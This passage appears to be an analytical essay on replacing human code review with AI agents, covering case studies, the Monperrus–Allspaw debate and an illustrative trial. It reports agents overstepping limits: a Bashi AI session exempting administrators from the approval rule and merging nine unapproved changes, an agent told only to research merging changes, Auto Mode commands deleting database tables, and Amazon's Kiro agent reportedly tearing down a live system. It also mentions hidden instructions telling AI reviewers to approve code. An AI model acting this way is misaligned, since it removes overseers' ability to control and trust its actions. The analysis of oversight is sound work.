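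paddo gives some idea of how many such faults there might be. On 51 occasions, a model from another company reviewed one of paddo's own changes after Claude had already done so, and on 29 of these it found a serious bug. One would have counted a refund twice. The numbers are rough, because a single large change supplied 12 of the 29 and some bugs may have arrived between the two reviews. paddo also ran Claude at medium effort, so the results don't show how many faults Anthropic's more elaborate process misses.

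Anthropic has begun selling parts of this process to other companies. According to its documentation, *Code Review* comments on changes but neither approves nor blocks them, so a team's existing review stays in place. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes a larger package with three agents that find problems, fix them, and help decide whether to merge.

In this package, an agent can answer a reviewer's comments while the author does something else. Osmani likes this because the author can concentrate and return to an updated change. But if a colleague objects that the code assumes US dollars, the agent may fix it before the author reads the objection. The code then meets the team's standard, but the author may make the same assumption next week. Edward Yang's advice to persuade the person behind the AI doesn't work if that person never sees the comment.

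### A startup that couldn't tell who had approved its code

A pipeline can also keep the appearance of human review while dropping much of its substance. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) documents this at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds software for analysing loans. Manji was its technical lead and worked with two other engineers.

Bashi AI was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of how a company protects its clients' data. To show that it controlled changes to its product, it required every change to pass a test and be approved by someone other than its author before entering the main version of the code.

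Manji was running many Claude Code sessions at once, mostly through a personal GitHub account. Some wrote code, while another read colleagues' changes, checked the test results and submitted approvals through the same account. GitHub recorded these as approvals by the technical lead.

Between 3 and 16 October 2026, people and agents merged 263 changes into the main version, excluding routine updates by bots. Every change had the required approval and a passing test. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from one of Manji's sessions. In some cases the session passed on Manji's decision, and in others Manji left the decision to the session. Manji kept no record of which, so an auditor would know whom to question about all 71 approvals, but Manji couldn't say which ones a person had decided.

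Manji could establish this much only by comparing GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the sessions. Claude Code deletes those transcripts after about 30 days. After that, the company would normally still have the approvals on GitHub but not the evidence that an agent had submitted them.

The sessions could also change the rule, because Manji's account had permission to. On 25 September, one session exempted administrators from the rule. That session and its helpers merged nine changes before removing the exemption about two hours later. None of the changes the company merged that day had an approval.

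The other two engineers also used agents but still supplied real review. One said that agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the comments, and that the engineer then checked the findings and decided what to post. This engineer usually read "a good part" of a change but not every line. Both engineers thought review was most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code. In one case, a new test that had passed the company's automatic check failed three of the five times an engineer ran it.

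The pipeline was worse at acting on what they found. In October the same engineer approved two changes on condition that somebody first fix a misleading figure. GitHub has no way to record a conditional approval, so both changes counted as approved and merged without the fix. The engineer later prepared a separate correction for one of them. A colleague who read the approval before merging would probably have noticed the condition.

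The pipeline preserved pacing better. The median time from opening a change to merging it rose from 1.0 hour to 21.7 hours after the company began enforcing its rule. Manji warns that a backlog and changes to the testing system also affected the figure. Still, 192 of the 263 merges relied on an engineer's approval, so they had to wait for one of two people and their agents.

### Letting agents approve their own commands

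Coding agents have a smaller review step built in, where the agent can ask the user for permission before it runs a command or edits a file. The user may have to answer hundreds of these requests in a single session.

People often give up on answering approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had chosen to approve everything automatically. In 31, the request didn't tell the user enough. A few reports involved both problems. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever is in that file.

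Companies have therefore reduced the number of approval requests. One way is to run the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can act without asking. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that this cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. Claude Code also has an Auto Mode, which decides for the user whether an action can proceed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that Anthropic introduced it partly because people were tired of approving actions.

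Auto Mode can miss the same hidden effects that people miss. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that Auto Mode allowed because the user had asked for them. One ran a deployment tool that also replaced a source code file with a comment. The other updated a database and also deleted three of its tables.

The paper's own system caught both by running each command in a sandbox, then showing an AI approver what the command had changed. The approver blocked the commands, and the agent found safe ways to do what the user wanted. A typical approval took 3.2 seconds. A person who sees only the name of a command can't match that, so this kind of automation looks clearly better at catching errors than asking the user.

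In an interview published by Willison, someone who works on Claude Code remembers often refusing its requests and asking whether it had checked a particular file. Each refusal gave the agent information about what careful work required, and the refusals were probably the most useful thing the person supplied. The same person now delegates much more because the models have improved.

The approvals were much less useful as feedback. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that someone who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired or in a hurry, so developers shouldn't treat the clicks as evidence of what the person wants. A model trained on those clicks would mostly learn to copy a habit, as would one trained on Cigna's batch denials.

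Automatic approval can also hide disagreement about standards. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) had reviewers judge whether 125 agent actions were too risky to run without asking. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Users who answer the requests themselves can each apply their own standard, but a program that answers for all of them applies a standard somebody chose for everyone, and users may not know what it is.

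Some systems automate only part of the review step. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform where an agent can normally edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but needs permission to submit a job or write anywhere else in the user's home folder. The designers worried that an agent might otherwise edit the settings that limit what it can do. The sessions at Bashi AI were able to edit their own limits in this way.

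### The pipelines compared

The table sets out what these accounts show about each function. "Not reported" means that the function may exist but nobody has described it.

| Function | Meta's RADAR | Claude Code team | Automatic approval of agents' commands | Bashi AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Kept: Meta's review tool logs each step | Kept: agents post their findings on the change | Kept, but Claude Code deletes its transcripts after about 30 days | Partly dropped: GitHub shows which account approved, but not who decided |
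| Accountability | Supplied another way for people's changes, through on-call rotations; not reported for agents' changes | Supplied another way: whoever lands a change owns it | Not reported | Partly dropped: nobody can say who decided 71 of 263 approvals |
| Pacing | Supplied another way: caps on runbooks and a landing delay | Supplied another way: gradual release | Mostly dropped: far fewer actions wait for a person | Kept for most changes, which waited for an engineer |
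| People's learning | Not reported: a favourable analysis without results | Supplied another way: people ask Claude, with no published test of what they learn | Not reported | Partly kept: two engineers still read parts of many changes |
| Feedback for machines | Partly kept: rejections and incidents affect which runbooks qualify | Supplied another way: incidents become test cases | Mostly dropped: users refuse fewer actions | Supplied another way: written corrections for later sessions |
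| Standards | Supplied another way: a fixed list of safe and risky signs | Supplied another way: Claude handles style | Supplied another way: one program decides for everyone | Not reported for people |

Every pipeline in the table keeps at least one of the six functions, and several of the replacements are sensible. Most of the gaps concern the effects on people. None of the accounts measures whether programmers still learn from one another's code or still agree about what good code is.

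### Why don't teams notice what they have lost?

Many teams measure little about code review. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the agents had written, but 24% said their organisations tracked nothing about code review. More organisations tracked how much AI they used (30%) than how many defects reached customers (22%).

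Organisations that do keep track usually count reverts, incidents and delays, which a team can see within days and trace to particular changes. Lost learning takes much longer to appear. DX argues that teams discover what they no longer understand during an outage or a handover between engineers, months after the review that would have explained it. By then nobody is likely to connect the problem to that review. At the payments company, for instance, an engineer might spend a week in March working out why a routine rounds to the nearest even digit. The company would record a slow week without linking it to the review it had skipped the previous summer.

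Some measures can improve as people learn less. Fung recommends tracking how soon new staff become effective, and reports that engineers on the Claude Code team now ship real code within their first week. This is good for the team and probably more enjoyable for the newcomer, but Claude helps with every change, so the measure can't separate the newcomer's knowledge from Claude's help.

A team can also lose a review function that it didn't realize was connected to what it automated. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) studied several software projects before and after they adopted GitHub Actions, a service that runs tests automatically. In two of them, Pandas and Spark, reviewers commented less often on test code after the change. Running a test doesn't show whether it tests the right thing, so reviewers still had reason to read the test code. Perhaps they assumed that a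 passing test was a sound one, though the study can't rule out other causes. Noticing the decline at all required going back through years of comments.

Asking whether an old process still serves its purpose can overlook its incidental functions. Fung recommends asking this of any process. She recalls a weekly meeting where people looked at their laptops except when giving their own reports. When she asked why they were holding it, everyone realised they didn't need it, and the team cancelled it. The question is good for getting rid of useless meetings, but a review step could fail this test while still teaching newcomers most of what they know.

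People may notice a loss if they have to deal with its effects themselves. The Bashi AI engineer who had asked for the misleading figure to be corrected ended up preparing one of the corrections. A newcomer who has never had a colleague explain the code has no such reminder, and is more likely to assume that people normally learn by asking an AI system.

The LeadDev survey suggests that accountability could disappear in a similar way, because people already disagree about who holds it. When asked who is accountable for a change that one AI agent writes, another reviews and an automatic system merges, 48% of respondents chose the person who requested it. Another 14% chose the person who approved it, although in that scenario there might be no human approver. Team members may not discover that they disagree until something goes wrong and each expects someone else to explain it.

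### Do laws and incidents protect a function?

Companies seem likely to keep the functions that a law requires or that an embarrassing failure has shown to be necessary, and the pipelines give this idea some support. Meta has people review even small changes to code that falls under the financial-reporting law. It also permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents. The Claude Code team added a limit after its reviewer spent more than 50 rounds on a single change overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to think again.

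But an outside requirement may preserve only the parts of review that an auditor can see. Bashi AI designed its approval rule to satisfy an audit, and all 263 merges met the rule on paper. By mid-October, 43 of the 71 changes that rested on a session's approval had reached the live product. Manji expects an auditor to assume that the technical lead gave those approvals, and recommends that companies disclose the practice. The company would pass an audit that checked only for approvals, even though it had lost track of who was making the decisions.

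Fixes made after incidents can also be weak. In August, a Bashi AI agent told to do research and take no action merged two changes anyway. The company responded to such problems by writing standing rules for later sessions. Of 45 rules it wrote in September and October, software fully enforced three and partly enforced seven. The other 35 worked only if an agent read and followed them.

Some functions survived even though no law or incident forced companies to keep them. Review tools keep logs automatically, so a company would have to make an effort to lose the basic record. Meta caps its runbooks because too many changes at once would clog the queue. CodeRabbit has a commercial reason to care about accountability. Most of its own low-risk changes ship without human review, but its chief executive, Harjot Gill, says it counts the defects each engineer introduces. Engineers who ship risky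 changes without asking for a review have to send their work to a human reviewer until their record improves.

So a company seems most likely to keep a function if keeping it takes little time or money, or if losing it would soon disrupt the company's own work. Four examples can't establish that as a rule, but it would explain why learning and shared standards get so little attention. After an outage, investigators will look for the change that caused it and the check that should have stopped that change. They are less likely to ask whether engineers would have recognised the fault sooner if they had still been reading one another's code.

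## Should the human step be kept, or its functions supplied another way?

If AI-run pipelines don't support learning and shared standards, a company could keep people reviewing, or it could teach people and settle standards elsewhere. In June 2026, Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, argued that companies should stop requiring human review of most code changes. In August, John Allspaw of Adaptive Capacity Labs replied that Monperrus had left out much of what reviewers do.

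### The case for ending mandatory review

Monperrus makes three claims:

1. Coding agents can serve every stated goal of code review, faster and more cheaply than people.
2. Having agents write code and people approve it is a dead end, because the approvals become rubber-stamping and the queue holds up the work.
3. For routine changes, human review now costs more than it is worth.

Monperrus presents no new data and relies on published research, which supports some of these claims better than others.

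The stated goals of code review are finding defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge and keeping the team aware of the code. Much of the evidence on defects comes from SWE-bench, which tests whether AI systems can fix real problems reported in open-source projects. The share of problems solved rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. Agents have improved further since, so they may well catch most of the errors a colleague would. However, agents in SWE-bench are given a report of each problem, while a reviewer has to notice problems without one.

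Agents would pass on knowledge by writing explanations and updating documentation whenever a change merges. Monperrus argues that these would be richer than a busy colleague's comments. They probably would be, but they help only if somebody reads them, and Monperrus cites no evidence that people do.

Monperrus's argument about rubber-stamping is that an agent can write hundreds of lines that look right but contain a subtle error, and the reviewer approves them because the tests pass and a proper examination would take too long. Monperrus's source for this is a 2015 paper about reviews at Microsoft, which predates coding agents.

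More direct evidence comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents in public projects, using 11,429 of their reviews from 2025. From the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same months.

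Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, partly because approvals were more closely related to how many agent changes a reviewer had already reviewed than to the date. But the agents also improved during 2025, and the study didn't measure code quality. Better code would get more approvals and fewer comments even if reviewers read every line. Most reviews still didn't end in approval, so the study suggests that scrutiny may be slipping but doesn't show that reviewers had stopped examining the code.

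Monperrus writes that developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review and often wait over 24 hours for useful comments. Waits vary a lot, and at Google they were usually much shorter.

Adding an AI reviewer doesn't necessarily shorten the wait. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that developers at one company acted on 73.8% of an AI reviewer's comments, but the average time to close a change rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. In one project, the time fell by about half. Monperrus could fairly reply that changes still had to wait for the company's human reviewers.

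The calculation is weakest in how it counts benefits. Monperrus measures the value of a human comment by the defects that agents would have missed, but the same paper cites research that found the main value of review in shared knowledge and code that is easier to maintain. Leaving out those benefits makes it much easier to conclude that review isn't worth its cost.

Monperrus's conclusion is also milder than the title, *The End of Code Review*. People would still approve high-risk changes, new designs, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. Monperrus accepts a "genuine risk" that teams will have fewer of the informal conversations that spread tacit knowledge (what people know but haven't written down), and proposes mentoring and pair programming (two people writing code together) as remedies.

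Monperrus also concedes two security risks. If the same family of models writes and reviews the code, the reviewer may share the writer's blind spots, so Monperrus recommends leaving security approval to advanced models that specialise in cybersecurity. An attacker could hide an instruction in the code telling the AI reviewer to approve it, and nobody has a complete defence against this.

### Allspaw's reply

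Allspaw (2026), in *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection*, objects that Monperrus splits review into functions, shows that an agent can perform each one, and concludes that the reviewer is redundant. Monperrus's reasoning repeats the substitution myth, and Allspaw gives several examples of what it leaves out.

One function of human review is to show when code is hard for people to understand. If an experienced engineer can't follow a change, the code may be too complicated or its purpose unclear. A language model can process almost any code, so a team can't conclude from a model's review that people will understand the code.

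Reviewers do raise this kind of problem. *Understanding Code Understandability Improvements in Code Reviews* (2024) examined 2,401 review comments that suggested improvements and found that 1,012 (42%) were about making the code easier to understand. An AI reviewer might be able to raise these problems too. The paper cites research in which developers were often confused by changes that were long or complex, or that dealt with several issues at once, and a program can detect some of those features without being confused.

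Even if only agents ever edit the code, human confusion about it matters for as long as people have to decide what to do when it fails, as Knight Capital's engineers did.

Reviewers also ask whether a change is needed at all. It may treat a symptom and leave the cause, or it may be two changes. Allspaw writes that review is often the last time anyone can be expected to ask. This claim rests on experience, not data. An AI reviewer that has read the original request could ask the same question. Still, the question probably matters more when agents write the code, because an author who has spent two minutes on a change has had less reason to wonder whether it was worth making.

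A reviewer may also remember things that never reach the code, such as last Tuesday's outage or the lawyers' instruction to stop logging a certain field. Monperrus would keep people for changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given, so Allspaw isn't quite fair in saying that Monperrus treats the code as the complete context. But those changes are hard to recognise, because an agent that hasn't been given the lawyers' instruction has no reason to call for help.

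Allspaw's claim that language models are poor at noticing what is missing from a change is more doubtful. Allspaw links to a benchmark of this weakness but gives no results for current models. An agent that can search the whole program can also look for error handling that nobody updated. Evidence that personal responsibility makes reviewers careful is mixed. Accountability helped students in experiments but made no significant difference to pilots.

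Allspaw's most general point is that a reviewer's functions work together. Suppose a reviewer at the payments company doesn't understand a change to the rounding routine. The reviewer holds it back, asks an accountant, learns that the books close that evening and writes the reason in the thread. The confusion caused a delay, which left time to learn something and record it. A company could supply a delay, a record and some training separately without any of them leading to that conversation. The argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it by comparing teams that keep reviewers with teams that supply each function separately.

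AI can also do the first reading without replacing the reviewer. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes an experiment at the company WirelessCar Sweden, where developers tried one tool that reviewed a change before they did and another that answered their questions. They generally preferred the AI to go first, but the preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

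### What do practitioners think causes what?

Agarwal and colleagues tried to map the wider argument. They collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads, removed irrelevant and older ones, and drew a random sample of 3,100. Language models labelled passages from three points of view, one neutral, one alert to harms and one alert to benefits, and attached a quotation to each label. Working largely by hand, the researchers then used the labels to build a diagram of 26 factors and 67 relationships between them.

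Most of the accounts begin with the problem that agents produce more code than people can read carefully, so reviewers skim or get tired. Polished code also makes reviewers less suspicious. Agent-written code is harder to judge because there is no human author who can explain the intention behind it.

People who review code shallowly understand less of it, which makes them worse at reviewing the next change. Even careful reviewers can lose this understanding if they look only at the overall design and leave the individual lines to AI.

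Practitioners expect review to slow everything down if a team requires it for every change, but to cause much less delay if the team reserves it for risky ones. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the team's expertise and how it organises the work, rather than AI itself, determine whether review gets better or worse.

Agarwal and colleagues describe their account of practitioners' opinions as a proposed theory, and they tested none of the relationships in it. They warn that their sources over-represent early adopters and companies with something to sell, and that AI may have written some of the sources. A large sample makes it less likely that they missed an important argument, but a popular argument can still be wrong. The practitioners disagree about whether fully automated review improves or harms code quality.

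The map suggests that Monperrus and Allspaw share a concern. If reviewers barely read the code, they catch few errors and learn little, so requiring a signature without allowing time to read helps with neither. It may even do harm by making a system look safer than it is, as Green argues about government algorithms.

Osmani describes how a team can get into this position without choosing to. Senior engineers used to read code faster than junior ones could write it, so review kept up. Faros AI studied 22,000 developers and found that merges without any review rose by 31.3% as teams used more AI. Faros sells products in this market, but it is believable that reviewers fell behind and unread code became normal.

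Osmani would decide how much review a change needs by asking what happens if it breaks, how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. These questions are more useful than a general rule for or against human review. A programmer working alone on a prototype has no colleagues to teach, while a team that will maintain a payment system for ten years has good reason to keep people reading its code.

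### Did Amazon bring reviewers back?

In March 2026, Amazon seemed to have become the first large company to reverse course and require more human review. Its shopping site had failed several times in a week, and an outage on 5 March reportedly led to 6.3 million lost orders. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, relays a Financial Times report about an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president. According to the report, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes.

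Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions.

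Internal documents complicate this account. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times had seen two versions of a briefing for a meeting about the outages. The earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the phrase before the meeting. That person may have been hiding an embarrassing fact or correcting a mistake.

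Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* draws on other outlets' reports of internal documents. For 90 days, engineers working on about 335 critical retail systems would reportedly need extra approvals, fuller documentation and automated checks.

Both accounts could be true if the extra approvals covered every critical change, with or without AI help. That fits the description of the 90-day reset. The rule requiring senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes remains unconfirmed, because the evidence for it is reports of an email and Amazon denies it.

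Amazon does confirm that it added a human check after an earlier incident. In December 2025, a tool that shows its cloud customers their costs went down in one region. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, writes that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had torn down and replaced part of a live system. Amazon instead blamed access controls that a person had misconfigured, and said its new safeguards included mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Quinn objects that peer review needs the kind of people Amazon had been laying off.

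None of these accounts reports whether the added reviews prevented anything, so the case is poor evidence that people should review AI-written code. The outdated wiki is more instructive because an engineer who asks an AI tool instead of a colleague relies on what somebody wrote down, and a colleague might have known that the page was wrong.

### Six substitutes

An organisation that automates a review step can try to supply each function separately:

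| Function | Substitute | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Decision records: short notes of what someone decided and why | Time to write them and keep them current | People investigating a problem can't find the reason, or find one that is out of date |
| Accountability | A named owner who can stop or undo the change | The owner's time | Owners can't explain their own changes when someone picks a few at random |
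| Pacing | An explicit rate limit | Useful changes wait | Managers raise the limit whenever work reaches it, without checking for faults |
| People's learning | Regular practice without AI | Slower work | People get worse at finding faults unaided |
| Feedback for machines | People read a random sample of what the AI cleared | Reading time | Readers approve faults that someone planted as a test |
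| Standards | Regular discussion of disputed cases | Several people's time at once | The same disagreement keeps coming back |

An agent can draft a decision record, but the person who asked for the change should supply the reason, since the agent may have to guess it. The record also needs a date and an owner, or it will end up like Amazon's wiki.

Naming an owner takes almost no effort, so a company could easily give one person hundreds of changes. An owner with no time to review them is in the same position as the employees who signed foreclosure affidavits. The company therefore has to limit how many changes each person owns and let them refuse more.

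A rate limit should cover the total number of changes, which RADAR's caps on individual runbooks don't.

Practice without AI should focus on the skills people will need if the AI fails or gives bad advice, such as finding the cause of an outage. The experience of the Polish endoscopists suggests that working unaided now and then may not be enough. Exercises with known answers at least let people find out what they missed.

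Reviewers of the random sample can start rubber-stamping too. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone recheck long runs of approvals. But a careful reviewer can also produce a long run. If 2% of changes are faulty, a reviewer who catches every fault still has a 36% chance of approving 50 in a row (0.98⁵⁰). Planting a few known faults, in copies that can't reach customers, is a more direct test of whether reviewers are reading carefully.

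Amazon's teams review incidents together, even when customers barely noticed them. A company could hold similar meetings about changes that caused no trouble but that two engineers would have judged differently.

Allspaw's point about functions working together also applies to this list. If someone reading the sample can't understand a change, they should be able to question its owner, lower the rate limit for that part of the program and bring the case to the next discussion. Otherwise the company will have six separate procedures, and a problem found in one may not be followed up in the others.

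### A trial at the payments company

Suppose a team of 40 engineers at the payments company does 400 reviews a week and wants to know how many of those reviews it needs. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

For two weeks, reviewers note what they did in each review, such as catching a fault, asking a question, explaining something or only approving. About 200 of the weekly reviews are for small fixes and routine updates, which reviewers seldom do more than approve. The other 200 include reviews of newcomers' work and code that moves money, and the team leaves those reviews unchanged. It also asks the accountants and on-call engineers what they would miss, in case the reviewers' notes leave something out.

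The team then picks half of the 200 simpler changes at random each week and lets an AI reviewer approve or reject them without a human. That automates 100 reviews, a quarter of the total, and leaves 100 similar changes with human reviewers for comparison. Random selection matters because an AI reviewer given only the safest changes would appear to do well even if it reviewed poorly.

Before starting, the team puts the six substitutes in place, chooses its indicators and sets a limit for each. It doesn't treat merges as a sign of success. A memo to Amazon's engineers, published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), calls measures such as the number of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed". Amazon finds that these measures currently correlate with better results, but the memo warns that they can do harm once people treat them as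 targets.

After 12 weeks, each group contains 1,200 changes:

| What the team checks | Indicator | Human review | AI review | Limit set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Changes reverted | 24 of 1,200 (2.0%) | 30 of 1,200 (2.5%) | At most 3% |
| Record | Changes whose reason an outsider can find in ten minutes | 15 of 20 | 17 of 20 | At least 15 |
| Accountability | Changes that their owner can explain unaided | 18 of 20 | 11 of 20 | At least 15 |
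| Pacing | Average time to find a fault | 3 days | 3 days | At most 4 days |
| People's learning | Planted faults that engineers find unaided | 31 of 40 before the trial | 29 of 40 after it | At least 28 |
| Feedback for machines | Planted faults that readers of the sample catch | – | 9 of 10 | At least 8 |
| Standards | Test changes on which at least four of five engineers agree | 14 of 20 before the trial | 13 of 20 after it | At least 12 |

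The difference in reverts could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 percentage points fewer reverts under AI review to 1.7 points more, so the trial can't rule out that AI review nearly doubles the revert rate. A team that couldn't tolerate that would need a longer trial.

The results for learning and standards are even weaker. The same engineers work with both groups of changes, so the team can only compare the engineers before and after the trial, and other things may have changed in between. Twelve weeks is also a short time for engineers to forget how a program works, so the team would need to repeat these tests after six months or a year.

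The trial fails most clearly on accountability. Owners could explain 18 of 20 changes that a colleague had reviewed but only 11 of 20 that the AI had approved, probably because they no longer expected anyone to ask. The team therefore plans to run the trial for another 12 weeks without expanding it, and asks owners to spend five minutes on each AI-approved change instead of two.

At ten minutes a review, automating 100 reviews a week saves about 17 hours. Owners now spend about eight of those hours on their changes and the accompanying records. Practice without AI takes another four hours, discussion three, and reading ten random changes nearly two, which uses up the whole saving.

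If the second trial succeeds and the team automates all 200 simpler reviews, it saves 33 hours and spends about 25, because the practice, the discussion and the sample don't have to grow. The net saving of eight hours is 12 minutes a week for each engineer. The team has a better reason to go ahead if its customers are waiting for those fixes.
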